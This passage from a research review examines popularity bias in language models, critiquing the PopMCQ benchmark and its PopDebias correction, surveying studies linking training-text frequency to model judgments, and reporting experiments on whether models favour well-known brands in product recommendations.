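| WebQuestions | 42.6% | about 47% |

The expected pattern appears only on WebQuestions. On EntityQuestions, by far the largest set, the trap condition was easier than the reverse condition. Phi-2 scored 67.9% in the trap condition and 41.9% in the reverse.

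Abdallah and colleagues suggest that this happens because the most famous wrong answers may fit the question badly, which makes them easy to rule out, while random or obscure ones may be more plausible. That is reasonable, but it means the conditions differ in more than popularity. A real pull toward famous answers could be offset by how easy the wrong ones are to rule out.

A further problem is that the researchers used random wrong answers in the reverse condition when a question had too few wrong answers less popular than the right one. This must have happened often, because on MuSiQue the options that models chose in that condition were on average slightly more popular than the right answers, which would be impossible if the right answer were always the most popular. Since this diluted the reverse condition but not the trap condition, the comparison would understate any difference between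 them.

The researchers also report that about 29% of the errors in the trap were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse condition. They treat these as errors that lack of knowledge can't explain. But changing the wrong options will change some answers anyway, so these errors should be compared with changes in the opposite direction. On EntityQuestions, 14.2% of answers were wrong in the trap and right in the reverse condition, while the accuracy figures imply that about 20.6% were right in the trap and wrong in the reverse condition. On MuSiQue, the corresponding figures were 17.4% and about 18%.

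Another check tests more directly whether models pass over answers they know. Five models first answered the MuSiQue questions with no options to choose from, and gave 1,529 correct answers between them. When the same models were given those questions in the trap, they picked the right option only 52% of the time. The researchers ran this check only in the trap, so we can't tell how many of these errors the models would also have made with obscure wrong options. Gemma-2-9B scored 33.5% on the questions it had already answered correctly and 33.6% on the full set, which suggests that the method of reading off a letter failed to capture what this model knew.

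### Larger commercial models

The results for commercial models fit a popularity bias better. On the 874 MuSiQue questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 65.1% in the baseline, 58.7% in the trap and 67.3% in the reverse condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%. The differences of about nine points between the trap and the reverse condition are too large to be chance with this many questions, and they are in the same direction as the results on rivers and cities.

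However, some of the published figures can't be right as defined. Abdallah and colleagues also report how often each model chose one of the two most popular options. In the trap the right answer is always the least popular, so no choice can be both correct and among the top two, and the two percentages can't add up to more than 100. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet they are 58.7% and 50.5%, a total of 109.2%. The totals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-mini are also above 107%. None of the 22 open models has this problem on MuSiQue. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the drop in accuracy is little more than a reason to repeat the experiment.

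In the trap, the correlation was −0.52 for GPT-4o, −0.61 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and −0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, also had negative correlations, and o1-mini's was the weakest of all at −0.41. As with the open models, a negative correlation in the trap is uninformative by itself. Accuracy fell 5.6 points between the baseline and the trap for o1-mini, 6.4 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 7.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the figures are sound, reasoning helped only a little here, whereas it nearly eliminated the effect of fame in the larger Qwen3 models.

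The researchers also tried a prompt that told four open models to think step by step. Accuracy in the trap rose by about 4 points for Llama-3-8B and fell by about 4 for Phi-4. This probably didn't test reasoning, because the prompt ended with "Answer:" and the usual scoring method took the next token as the model's choice, before the model could write out any reasoning. Warning models that popular options might be wrong also had mixed effects, raising accuracy by about 3 points for Llama-3-8B and lowering it by about 4 for Qwen2.5-7B.

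### Do wrong answers cluster on the most famous option?

The trap allows another test for popularity bias. Even if every wrong option is more popular than the right one, a model biased toward popular answers should prefer the most popular of the three.

The benchmark's high-popularity selection rate appears to measure this. The paper's appendix defines a choice as popular if it ranks first or second in popularity among the four options, so a model that guesses at random will score 50%. The abstract reports that models chose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time in the trap, but this figure is for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MuSiQue. The average over all models and question sets was 53.6%.

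The right answer ranks fourth in the trap, so every error falls in one of the top three places. If errors were random, two thirds of them would fall in the top two. On MuSiQue, the share was between 93% and 96% for all 22 models.

That apparent preference for fame is enormous, but too uniform to be believable. Falcon-7B, whose accuracy was close to chance, chose the right answer 26% of the time, one of the top two options 71% of the time and the third-ranked option only 3% of the time. A model that favored famous answers would choose the least famous option least often, and a model that was guessing would choose all four about equally.

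Tied scores are the likely explanation. If the three wrong options are about equally popular, and tied options share a rank, hardly any option will rank third. The popularity scores, which run from 0 to 1, support this. On average, the wrong options that models chose scored 0.71 to 0.75 higher than the right answer for all 22 models, whether they were guessing or fairly accurate. A model that favored the most famous option should show a noticeably larger gap than one that was guessing, and none did. The trap can't show which wrong option models favor, because the wrong options are too similar in popularity.

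The "None of the above" condition is better suited to this because it has one very popular wrong option and two obscure ones. Abdallah and colleagues report that models chose the popular option 34% of the time and the correct "None of the above" 11% of the time. The two obscure options received the remaining 55%, an average of about 27.5% each, so the popular option had a modest advantage over them. The low score for "None of the above" is a separate matter and seems to depend on how a model responds to that phrase. On MuSiQue, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose it for 69% of the questions and Llama-3.2-1B never did.

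The advantage also varied between question sets. Falcon-7B never chose "None of the above" on MuSiQue but otherwise seems to have guessed, so its choices provide a rough baseline. Their average popularity on MuSiQue was 0.36, compared with 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B's wrong choices. On EntityQuestions, the averages were 0.35 for Falcon-7B and 0.36 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B therefore leaned toward famous names on MuSiQue but hardly at all on EntityQuestions.

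The direct contest also points to a small effect. With one very famous wrong option and two moderately famous ones, average accuracy was 2.4 points below the baseline. Llama-3-8B lost 4.6 points on MuSiQue and Qwen2.5-7B lost 6.2. Some of the drop may be due to plausibility rather than fame, because GPT-4o rated the more popular wrong answers as slightly more plausible (rank correlations of about 0.2).

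### PopDebias: correcting the bias or giving away the answer?

Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction, PopDebias, which they report raises accuracy by up to 54.1 points without retraining the model. It treats the probability a model gives to each option as the product of two things: a prior that favours popular options, and the model's belief about the answer with popularity taken out. Dividing by the prior should recover the belief. In practice, PopDebias multiplies each option's probability by a weight:

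weight = 1 − b × (popularity of the option / popularity of the most popular option)

The number b sets the strength of the penalty. A value of 0 changes nothing, and a value of 1 leaves the most popular option with no chance. After the weighting, the method rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and moves them all closer to 25%, which lowers the model's confidence but normally doesn't change the order of the options.

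In the paper's worked example, a model gives 40% to a wrong option with a popularity of 0.92 and 20% to the right answer, which has a popularity of 0.35. With b at 0.73, their weights are 0.27 and 0.72. Multiplying the probabilities by these weights gives 0.107 for the wrong option and 0.144 for the right answer. The other two options end up with 0.131 and 0.102, so the right answer has the highest score of the four.

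The crucial step is choosing b. The researchers set aside about 10% of the questions, with their answers, and fitted a regression to predict how much more popular the model's choice is than the right answer. For the remaining questions, the regression estimates b from the options' popularity and the model's probabilities, without using the right answers.

In the trap, this amounts to learning which option is right, because the right option is always the least popular. It therefore gets the smallest penalty, and the correction can turn wrong answers into right ones but never the reverse. Someone who ignored the question and always picked the least popular option would score 100%, while PopDebias raised the average from 43.8% to 75.8%.

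The pattern of gains confirms that much of the improvement comes from the popularity scores, not the models. DeepSeek-V2-Lite gained the most, rising 54.1 points, from 31.1% to 85.2%, on MuSiQue. On average it had given its chosen option a probability of only 33%, so a small penalty was enough to change its answer. Gemma-2-9B, which had given its chosen option an average probability of 83%, gained 20.7 points. Falcon-7B rose from 27.4% to 81.4% on EntityQuestions, and no correction can extract that much knowledge from a model that was barely better than guessing.

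In the baseline, where the wrong options are random, the average gain was 7.2 points. Falcon-7B gained 12.5 points on EntityQuestions in this condition too. The baseline is a fairer test, but obscurity is still a clue to the right answer. In all four question sets, most of the right answers are obscure, while GPT-4o was told to include six to eight well-known names among the 20 wrong answers.

PopDebias produced a gain of 2.5 points in the reverse condition, which the researchers take as a sign that it has little effect on models when popularity and truth agree. But when the right answer is the most popular option, it gets the largest penalty, so PopDebias can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. The gain must come from the questions with random wrong options, where the right answer may not be the most popular. If the right answer were the most popular option in every question, PopDebias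 might well cause a loss.

Penalizing popular options could easily reduce accuracy on ordinary exams. *The role of the availability heuristic in multiple choice answering behaviour* (2026), later retitled *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), compares how often right and wrong options occur in Wikipedia. In three large sets of questions, the right answers were more common. Always choosing the most common option, without reading the question, gave scores 13.5% to 32.9% above guessing. A model would gain from leaning toward familiar answers on those questions, and a correction fitted to PopMCQ would push it away from the right ones.

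## Does the bias come from how often a name appears in training text?

PopDebias is meant to correct a prior in favour of popular options. The usual explanation is that the model has seen famous names more often in training. Researchers have tested several parts of this explanation, but mostly with factual questions or judgments of fame itself.

### From frequent names to favourable judgments

In pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next word, and its penalty is larger the lower the probability it gave to the actual next word. The average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If one firm's name follows a certain kind of phrase in 40 of every 1,000 cases and another's in 10, the best predictions are 4% and 1%. The model can learn to give the first name four times the probability of the second without learning anything about either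 firm's products.

A name that appears often in training text also appears alongside more facts, and the model has more chances to learn each one. This helps explain why models recall more facts about famous entities.

When the model has to choose between two names, the effect is roughly this:

odds of choosing A over B = prior odds × strength of the evidence for A over B

If someone asks whether Alder or Birch makes the more reliable pump, and the model's prior favours Alder by 4 to 1, the model chooses Alder with a probability of 80% when it has no other information. If it also sees a test report that is twice as likely to exist if Birch is better than if Alder is, the odds become 4 × ½, or 2 to 1. This evidence is too weak to overcome the prior, so the model still favours Alder, with a probability of 67%. A report that is 20 times as likely to exist if Birch is better is strong enough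 to overcome the prior. The odds fall to 4 × 1/20, or 1 to 5, and Alder's probability drops to 17%.

The 4 to 1 prior is sound if the more frequently named firm is better in 80% of such pairs. If it is better in only half of them, the probability that Alder is the better firm should have been 33% after the weak report.

A good next-word predictor uses how often a name appears in a particular kind of sentence, which can differ greatly from how often it appears overall. Al Capone's name, for example, appears in far more text than any Chicago accountant's, but rarely in sentences recommending someone for treasurer. Overall frequency will inflate judgments of merit only if the model fails to distinguish these two frequencies, or if people write more praise about things that are named often.

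Some evidence supports the first step, that models give higher probability to names that appear more often in their training text. Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2024), in *All Entities are Not Created Equal*, had a Llama model write ten sentences about each of about 3,500 entities. They blanked out the entity's name and measured the probability that three models gave to it. The rank correlation between this probability and the entity's number of Google hits was 0.88 for BERT, 0.87 for Llama and 0.71 for BART. These models are small or old, and Google hits are only a rough guide to how often a name appears in their training text.

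*LMEnt* tests how a learned association competes with evidence in the prompt. The researchers trained small models on Wikipedia and chose questions that the 1-billion-parameter version could answer. Before each question they inserted a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and checked whether the model followed it. The model did so most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. As the formula predicts, the same kind of evidence had less influence on a stronger association. Resisting a false statement is desirable, so this is not an example of bias.

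### The OLMo exposure study

Mozafari and colleagues ran the most direct study of exposure and judgments of fame. They indexed the whole training corpus of OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, 7.4 trillion tokens in all. They then drew 5,000 entities at random from Wikidata for each of five types: people, locations, organisations, works of art and products. They kept the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned entities of each type, for a total of 2,000.

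The researchers asked the two models about popularity in two ways. In the direct method, the model gave each entity a popularity score from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three attempts. In the pairwise method, the model chose the more popular of two entities and briefly justified its choice, and the researchers took the majority answer from three attempts.

To turn the pairwise choices into a ranking, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each entity a positive number called its strength, and assumes that

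probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

An entity with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. The method finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable and ranks the entities by them. When every entity is compared with every other equally often, this produces the same order as counting wins. The study seems to have compared all pairs equally often, since it used about 4.8 million prompts.

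The table shows the average rank correlation with exposure over the five types.

| Measure | All entities | 200 most mentioned | 200 least mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B model, direct scores | 0.614 | 0.302 | 0.235 |
| 7B model, pairwise choices | 0.737 | 0.450 | 0.283 |
| 32B model, direct scores | 0.753 | 0.358 | 0.243 |
| 32B model, pairwise choices | 0.795 | 0.509 | 0.308 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.408 | 0.101 |

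Pairwise choices matched exposure better than direct scores did, and on average the larger model's judgments matched it better than the smaller model's. There were exceptions, such as the 200 most-mentioned people, for whom the correlation between direct scores and exposure fell from 0.480 in the 7B model to 0.126 in the 32B model.

### Do these correlations show that exposure shapes the judgments?

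Mozafari and colleagues conclude that pretraining statistics largely explain the models' judgments of popularity, and that these judgments match exposure more closely than they match page views. The evidence for this is weaker than the numbers make it look.

Sampling only the extremes raises the models' overall correlations with exposure, just as it does for page views. A model that could tell the 200 most-mentioned entities from the 200 least-mentioned ones, but ordered the entities within each group at random, would have a rank correlation with exposure of about 0.75. The 32B model's 0.795 is only a little higher, so most of it could come from telling very famous things from very obscure ones. The correlations within the two groups, 0.509 and 0.308, are more informative about finer distinctions, but they probably understate the relationship across all 5,000 entities because each group covers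 only a narrow part of the range.

The main table also compares exposure with the models' judgments and with page views, but the paper never reports how well the judgments correlate with page views. If the reported correlations of 0.795 and 0.755 came from a single set of entities, this missing correlation could be anything from 0.20 to almost 1. The models' judgments might therefore match page views better than they match exposure.

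Even a strong correlation between how often a name appears and how models judge it would not show that frequency causes the bias. Text about famous people often reports their record sales, awards or crowds. A model could infer that a singer is popular from one sentence about selling 50 million albums, regardless of how often the singer's name appears. Because names that appear often also tend to appear with such evidence of fame, only an experiment that changes the text can separate the two effects.

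Most importantly for popularity bias, the prompts asked the models which entity was more popular, not which was better. A name's frequency is a reasonable basis for judging popularity. A model could know exactly how famous each vacuum cleaner brand is and still rate the brands only on suction.

### Removing and adding documents

There is better evidence that exposure affects what models know. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

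Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice to test whether the documents caused the difference. Before the second run, they picked 100 questions from each band of document counts and deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of one of those questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that had originally had many such documents. It changed little on questions that had few, most of which the first model had already got wrong. The second model also trained for fewer steps, which may account for some of the drop.

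The name's own frequency mattered less than how often it appeared with the answer. When the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of mentions of either one alone no longer predicted accuracy. Similarly, *LMEnt* reports that for its 1-billion-parameter model, the number of passages mentioning both entities predicted correct answers better than mentions of either entity or Wikipedia page views. A model may therefore get a particular fact about a famous name wrong even if the name appears often in its training text.

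Repetition doesn't guarantee that a fact stays learned, either. *LMEnt* tested its model every 20,000 training steps and found that it both learned and forgot more of the facts that appeared often. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, and learned 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer. The model probably forgot more of the frequent facts partly because it had learned more of them. Wording may matter too. Among the most frequent facts, the ones the model got right came more often from passages that named both entities instead of writing "he" or "the team".

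Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, changed the training text more selectively than Kandpal and colleagues did. They took early versions of OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters and repeated a short stretch of training with some documents replaced. When they replaced the documents that mentioned both entities in a fact the model had originally learned during that stretch, accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either entity, the models didn't learn the facts at all. This meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, but accuracy on other facts barely changed. Adding documents that mentioned both entities made the models learn facts earlier.

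They also swapped the pronouns, for example from "he" to "she", in documents that mentioned professions with a strong gender stereotype. The retrained models then relied less on the stereotype when working out which person a pronoun referred to. This shows that editing the training text can alter a model's biases as well as its knowledge, but the edit changed what the text associated with each profession, not how often a particular entity appeared.

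### Making every country equally frequent

The experiment closest to popularity bias varied how evenly the training text mentioned entities. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch and tested whether they could identify the larger of two countries. In one version of the training text, mentions per country ranged from 26 to 165,998, as they might in ordinary web text. In another, the researchers selected documents so that almost every country had about 10,000 mentions. Models this small can't learn the comparison from ordinary text, so 0.1% of the training data was artificial sentences stating which of two countries was larger.

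Every 200 steps, the researchers tried to predict the model's choices from three factors: which country appeared more often in its training text, which came first in the question, and which was larger. They measured the importance of each factor by how much worse the predictions became without it.

When the training text mentioned some countries more often than others, the models went through three phases. They first tended to pick the country they had seen more often, a tendency that peaked around step 200 of 7,560 and had faded by step 1,000. They then relied on the order of the names, and only later on the countries' actual areas. The first phase was much weaker when the ordinary text mentioned every country equally often. It almost disappeared when the artificial sentences did too, and in that case the models learned the correct answers soonest.

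This is good causal evidence that uneven exposure makes small models choose frequent names, at least for a while. One weakness is that the researchers couldn't change the number of mentions without also changing the subject matter. To even out how often countries were mentioned, they dropped documents about American politics and added ones about, say, fruit in Madagascar. The result also differed when the models compared people's birth years. In that task, the early preference for frequent names depended mainly on the artificial sentences.

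Chan and colleagues report that the bias never disappeared completely. Even late in training, the models did better when the larger country was also the one mentioned more often. Some of that gap could exist because those pairs are easier. Frequently mentioned countries tend to be larger, and the pairs in which they are the right answer probably have bigger differences in area.

The same phases appear in much larger models trained on ordinary text alone. Chan and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters on nine kinds of comparison, each with one task asking for the larger item and one asking for the smaller. At the 32B model's first available checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of the 18 tasks. These included eight of the nine tasks that asked for the smaller item, so at that stage the model tended to name the familiar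 option whichever question it was given. The fully trained models in Lehmann and colleagues' study instead seemed to use fame as a sign of size.

By the end of this stage of training, the 32B model correctly identified the larger country in 78% of pairs regardless of the order of the names. The 1B and 7B models never learned to compare areas and kept relying on word order. A large enough model therefore seems to choose the more frequent name early in training and mostly stop doing so with further training, at least when the text contains the facts needed for a better answer.

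All these experiments test facts or word associations. No published experiment appears to have added or removed mentions of an entity in training and then measured how highly the model rates its quality. Researchers could invent several firms, write equally neutral articles about each, and train a model on text that repeats the articles about some firms a hundred times as often. They could then ask the model to rate identical products from all the firms. Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that exposure alone raises judgments of merit is an extrapolation from simpler tasks.

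### When frequent names do worse

A high count doesn't always mean that a model has read a lot about the entity. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, compiled 58,086 names associated with Arab or Western culture, in both Arabic and English. They gave models short texts and asked them to extract the name of the dish, place or person mentioned. They estimated each name's frequency from mC4, a public collection of web text.

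Accuracy was best for names that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. It was lower for some kinds of rare names, but it also dropped for names that appeared more than a million times. That drop was much steeper in Arabic than in English, largely because many of the most frequent Arabic names are also ordinary words. For example, the name of the dish makloube also means "flipped". Models with about 70 billion parameters extracted barely 70% of the most frequent Arab place names that have a second meaning, while most models extracted nearly 90% of the most frequent ones that don't.

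This ambiguity can look like cultural favouritism. In Arabic, Llama-3.3-70B extracted 96% of Western place names and 81% of Arab ones. In English, where the Arab names have no second meaning, it extracted nearly all of both. Adding more Arabic training text might not close the gap, since that text would also contain more ordinary uses of the same words. However, the task tests how well models pick out the names, not how highly they rate them.

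The evidence that popularity also makes answers less consistent is weaker. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty, 2024) tested Llama-2 models on ten wordings of each question and found that answer quality varied more for popular subjects. But a model that always answers wrongly about an obscure subject will score zero on all ten wordings, which counts as perfect consistency. The variation could therefore increase with popularity just because the models sometimes answer correctly.

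### What later training changes

Pretraining is not the only stage that affects a model's preferences. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 current models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately to recommend some brands and pick one. In 26 categories, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand. Models most often named Nike but picked Brooks for running shoes, and named Chrome but picked Firefox as a browser. If models favoured the most frequent name in training text, both questions would have produced the same answer.

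Part of the difference was already present after pretraining. Parikh tested the pretrained version of Tulu 3, an open model, by having it complete sentences about web browsers. It named Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts when the sentence recommended a good browser, and Chrome in 10 when the sentence was about a well-known browser. Next-word training should produce this difference if people mention different browsers when giving advice than when listing famous ones.

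The preference then grew in a later stage called preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Parikh compared three open models before and after this stage. The probability of choosing the brand the panel picked over the one it named rose by 24 points for OLMo 3 7B, 16 for OLMo 3.1 32B and 11 for Tulu 3 8B. The stage tended to favour brands that were less obvious to the pretrained model, though the correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.23.

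The source of this shift is unclear. The models can't have learned it from many direct examples, because the preferred answers in OLMo's 260,000 pairs recommended one of the picked brands only three times. Parikh suspects it came from the other models that helped decide which answers were better. GPT-4o rated the answers used to train Tulu, and training moved Tulu's picks 8 points toward the brands that a later version of GPT-4o recommends. The timing is also somewhat uncertain. When Parikh sampled answers from OLMo 3 7B instead of reading probabilities, the change appeared one stage later, during reinforcement learning.

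Two of these models are from the same OLMo releases that Mozafari and colleagues studied. A model's judgments of fame can evidently follow its training text while its recommendations move away from the most obvious name. However, the brands that replaced the market leaders, including Apple, Hermès and Singapore Airlines, are also well known. Parikh didn't compare them with little-known brands of the same quality.

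## Do models recommend well-known products over equally good ones?

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three commercial models which product to buy from a list of one real, well-known brand and nine invented ones. They wrote the product descriptions themselves to make the products equal in quality.

### One real brand against nine invented ones

The main experiments used skincare products. The real brands were CeraVe for moisturiser and cleanser, Paula's Choice for exfoliant and EltaMD for sunscreen. GPT-4o-mini generated names for the fictional rivals, such as AquaVita Rejuvenate, and Chu and Hou discarded any name that had more than 100 Google results or that a model seemed to recognise. The ten products in each list had the same ingredients, volume and price, and each had a 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. Chu and Hou prompted the models in English or Chinese to recommend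 one product to a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin.

GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash picked the real brand in all 670 valid trials, whereas a model that ignored names would pick it about 10% of the time. They also picked the real brand in all 213 valid trials with USB cables (Anker) and AA batteries (Duracell), whose quality is easier to compare before buying.

The real brand's advantage mostly disappeared when a competing product had better specifications. Chu and Hou next had the models choose between the real brand and a single invented rival. When both had good specifications or both had bad ones, the models picked the real brand 97% of the time. When only the rival had good specifications, they picked the real brand 3% of the time.

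Chu and Hou improved one feature of the invented product at a time, in four steps, to find out how small a difference was enough for it to win. The table shows how often the invented brand won.

| Feature improved | No advantage | Smallest advantage | Three larger advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | 6.0% | 64.3% | 75% to 77% |
| Price | 3.6% | 66.8% | 79% to 82% |
| Number of reviews | 4.2% | 79.7% | 87% to 90% |
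| Ingredients | 4.2% | 77.3% | 77% to 86% |

Chu and Hou estimate from these rates that the invented brand would win half the time with a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. They got the 0.075 figure by drawing a straight line between the results for no advantage and for the smallest advantage tested, about 0.1 stars. The real threshold could be anywhere in between, and perhaps any visible difference would be enough.

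It also describes an average of three models that behaved very differently. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 83% with Gemini and 22% with Claude. With larger advantages, it still never won more than 42.5% of the time with Claude, so there is no tipping point to report for that model. Claude did usually switch when the rival's specifications were better overall; otherwise the real brand would have won far more than 3% of those trials.

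In a further experiment with 14,395 trials, the models ranked ten products, and Chu and Hou calculated how much of the variation in rank each factor explained. Product specifications explained 82.4%, position in the list 6.5% and brand 1.2%. But brand's share depends on how much the researchers varied quality. Products with high specifications came first and those with low specifications came close to last, whatever their name. At medium quality, the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 and an invented one 5.6. The 1.2% is an average over all three quality levels, so it would probably have been larger if the products had been more alike, as many competing moisturisers are.

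### Invented evidence works too

A small advantage is enough for an invented brand to win, and a sentence of advertising can have the same effect. Chu and Hou kept the specifications identical but added a claim to the invented product's description that dermatologists had helped develop it and a peer-reviewed trial had confirmed its effect. The invented brand then won 73% of the time, about as often as it would have with a rating 0.17 stars higher. The rate was 99% with Gemini, 69% with GPT-4o-mini and 55% with Claude. Claims that stocks were limited raised the invented brand's win rate to only 12%.

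More extravagant claims, including a partnership with a Stanford laboratory and an international award, raised GPT-4o-mini's rate to 93% but lowered Claude's to 9%, possibly because Claude judged them implausible.

The claim about the trial helped a product only when it set that product apart. In lists of ten, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20% when one invented rival made the claim. It recovered to 55% when three rivals made it and to 94% when all nine did. In 1,414 experimental trials, the models never recommended a rival that lacked the claim when other rivals made it. This fits Chu and Hou's interpretation that the models use the brand as a tiebreaker, which matters most when nothing else separates the products.

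### Is it a mistake to pick the known name in a tie?

A brand that wins all 670 comparisons against products with the same description has the largest possible equal-merit gap, but the model's preference could be consistent and still tiny. If a model expects buyers to be very slightly happier with CeraVe, CeraVe is its best single recommendation every time. The strength of the preference can be measured by how much better a competing product must be before the model recommends it instead. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini switched for a small quality advantage, while Claude required a considerably larger one.

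A slight preference for well-known products is easy to defend, because the description of an unknown product may be false, and a firm with a reputation to lose has more reason to deal with complaints. But the invented products were each described as having 5,000 reviews, so many people would have tried them. Using fame as a tiebreak is sound if well-known products turn out better than obscure ones with the same price and rating. Researchers can't test this with invented products, because nobody can use them. They would need pairs of real products with matching listings and independent tests of how well each product works.

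Even a sound tiebreak can give one firm all the recommendations. A human adviser might say the products are equivalent and mention several, but the prompt required the models to name exactly one.

### Favour for known brands or distrust of invented ones?

The models may have favored CeraVe itself, or they may have penalized unfamiliar names. Chu and Hou offer two arguments against the second explanation. If models strongly penalized unfamiliar names, a small rating advantage would not be enough to offset the penalty, but for cables and batteries an advantage of only about 0.09 stars tipped the choice to the invented brand. A general penalty should also help every real brand equally, but with the smallest rating advantage the invented brand beat Duracell 67% of the time and Anker only 43%.

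The first argument rules out strong distrust but not mild distrust. In a choice between a known and an unknown name, a small bonus for the known name has the same effect as a small penalty for the unknown one. The second argument is better evidence that the real brand matters, but cables and batteries are also different products, and a model might reasonably apply a stricter standard to cables.

Comparing real brands that differ in fame can separate the two explanations. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) makes this comparison using 24 shopping questions from Italy about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. For each question, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity Sonar and DeepSeek V3.2 ranked five product pages from companies' own websites. The researchers changed the names on one page and left the rest of its text alone. They chose the replacement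 brands so that the better-known one had at least four times as many Google searches as the other.

| Names compared on the same page | Average gain in rank |
| --- | --- |
| Its own brand and product, over an invented brand and product | 0.44 places |
| A less-known real brand, over an invented brand | 0.19 places |
| A better-known real brand, over a less-known one | 0.05 places (not statistically significant) |

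The last two comparisons used only invented product names. Monaco and colleagues used the replacement brands' real product names instead for the 15 questions where this was possible. The better-known brand then gained 0.27 places over the invented brand, and the less-known brand gained 0.29.

So a recognised name helped, but greater fame did not clearly help more. This pattern is more like the recognition heuristic, in which people favour a name they know over one they don't, than a preference that grows with fame. A real firm that the model does not recognise might do as badly as an invented one, but nobody has tested that here.

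The effect, a gain of 0.44 places out of five, was also much smaller than in Chu and Hou's lists. This is probably because real pages differ in price, features and wording, so fewer products are tied and the name matters less. Better wording did not make up for an unknown name. When Monaco and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite the page without changing any facts, the page rose only 0.02 places.

### Famous brands still get more mentions

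In ordinary use, a model has to come up with the candidates itself instead of ranking five pages it is given. Monaco and colleagues also put 80 shopping questions to three of the models and collected 19,200 answers. Among the 1,176 brands that came up often enough to analyse, those with ten times as many Google searches appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred. Most brands appeared in very few answers, so this difference is larger than it sounds. When the models could search the web, the most popular fifth of brands got 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions as the average brand, depending on the model.

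These answers can't show whether the popular brands deserved the extra mentions, since those brands may have better products or sell more of the products that the questions asked about. Still, comparing the two experiments suggests that fame makes a brand more likely to be on the list of candidates but has little effect on how it ranks against a less-known real brand on the same list. A shopper who already has several products in mind could therefore get less biased advice by pasting in the products' details than by asking an open question.

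### Does searching the web remove the advantage?

If famous brands get more mentions because of what the model learned in training, web search might help by bringing in other brands. Monaco and colleagues asked every question with search on and off. Popularity was associated with almost the same increase in mentions either way, 0.89 extra answers per hundred with search and 0.87 without. The comparison is weaker for Gemini, which searched in only 44% of the cases where it could, while GPT-5.5 and Perplexity nearly always searched.

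One possible reason is that the model chooses what to search for, and searching for a brand by name turns up pages about it. GPT-5.5 writes its first query before it has seen any web page, so a brand name in that query must come from the model's memory unless the user supplied it. For travel questions, the first round of searches included 45% of the most popular brands that later appeared in the answer, but only 7% of the least popular ones. For insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%, and in the other two sectors the difference was not significant.

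Industry figures suggest the same pattern. Search Engine Land's *AI models favor familiar brands in search* reports a study by geoSurge, a vendor with a commercial interest in how brands appear in AI answers. The study covered 66 questions from American buyers and 13,281 searches, of which only 31% named a company. According to geoSurge, models searched for 55.7% of the brands they remembered best and 17.4% of the others.

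These figures show an association but are not evidence that memory causes the searches. PinMeTo's *AI models search for the brands they already remember*, another vendor's page, explains that geoSurge measured memory and searching on different models. Brands that one model remembers well may be the largest in their market, and so the obvious ones for any model to look up. There are also exceptions, such as Gemini's search for the payment provider Lemon Squeezy, which geoSurge had not counted as remembered.

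A model may also search and then recommend, from memory, a brand that was not in the results. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) found that 43% to 52% of recommendations from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were for brands that appeared nowhere in the model's queries or in the addresses, titles and excerpts of the results. For GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, the share was 8% to 29%. The researchers all work for Unusual, which sells AI marketing services. They did not record the full text of the pages that the models opened, so some of these brands may have come from those pages. Monaco and colleagues checked the full text and found 95.5% of the brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned, and 97.3% of those that Perplexity mentioned, in at least one source.

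Search evidently influences the answers. Monaco and colleagues found that two answers to the same question mentioned more of the same brands when they came from more similar searches. But this doesn't mean search corrects the bias toward famous brands, because the web itself contains more pages about them.

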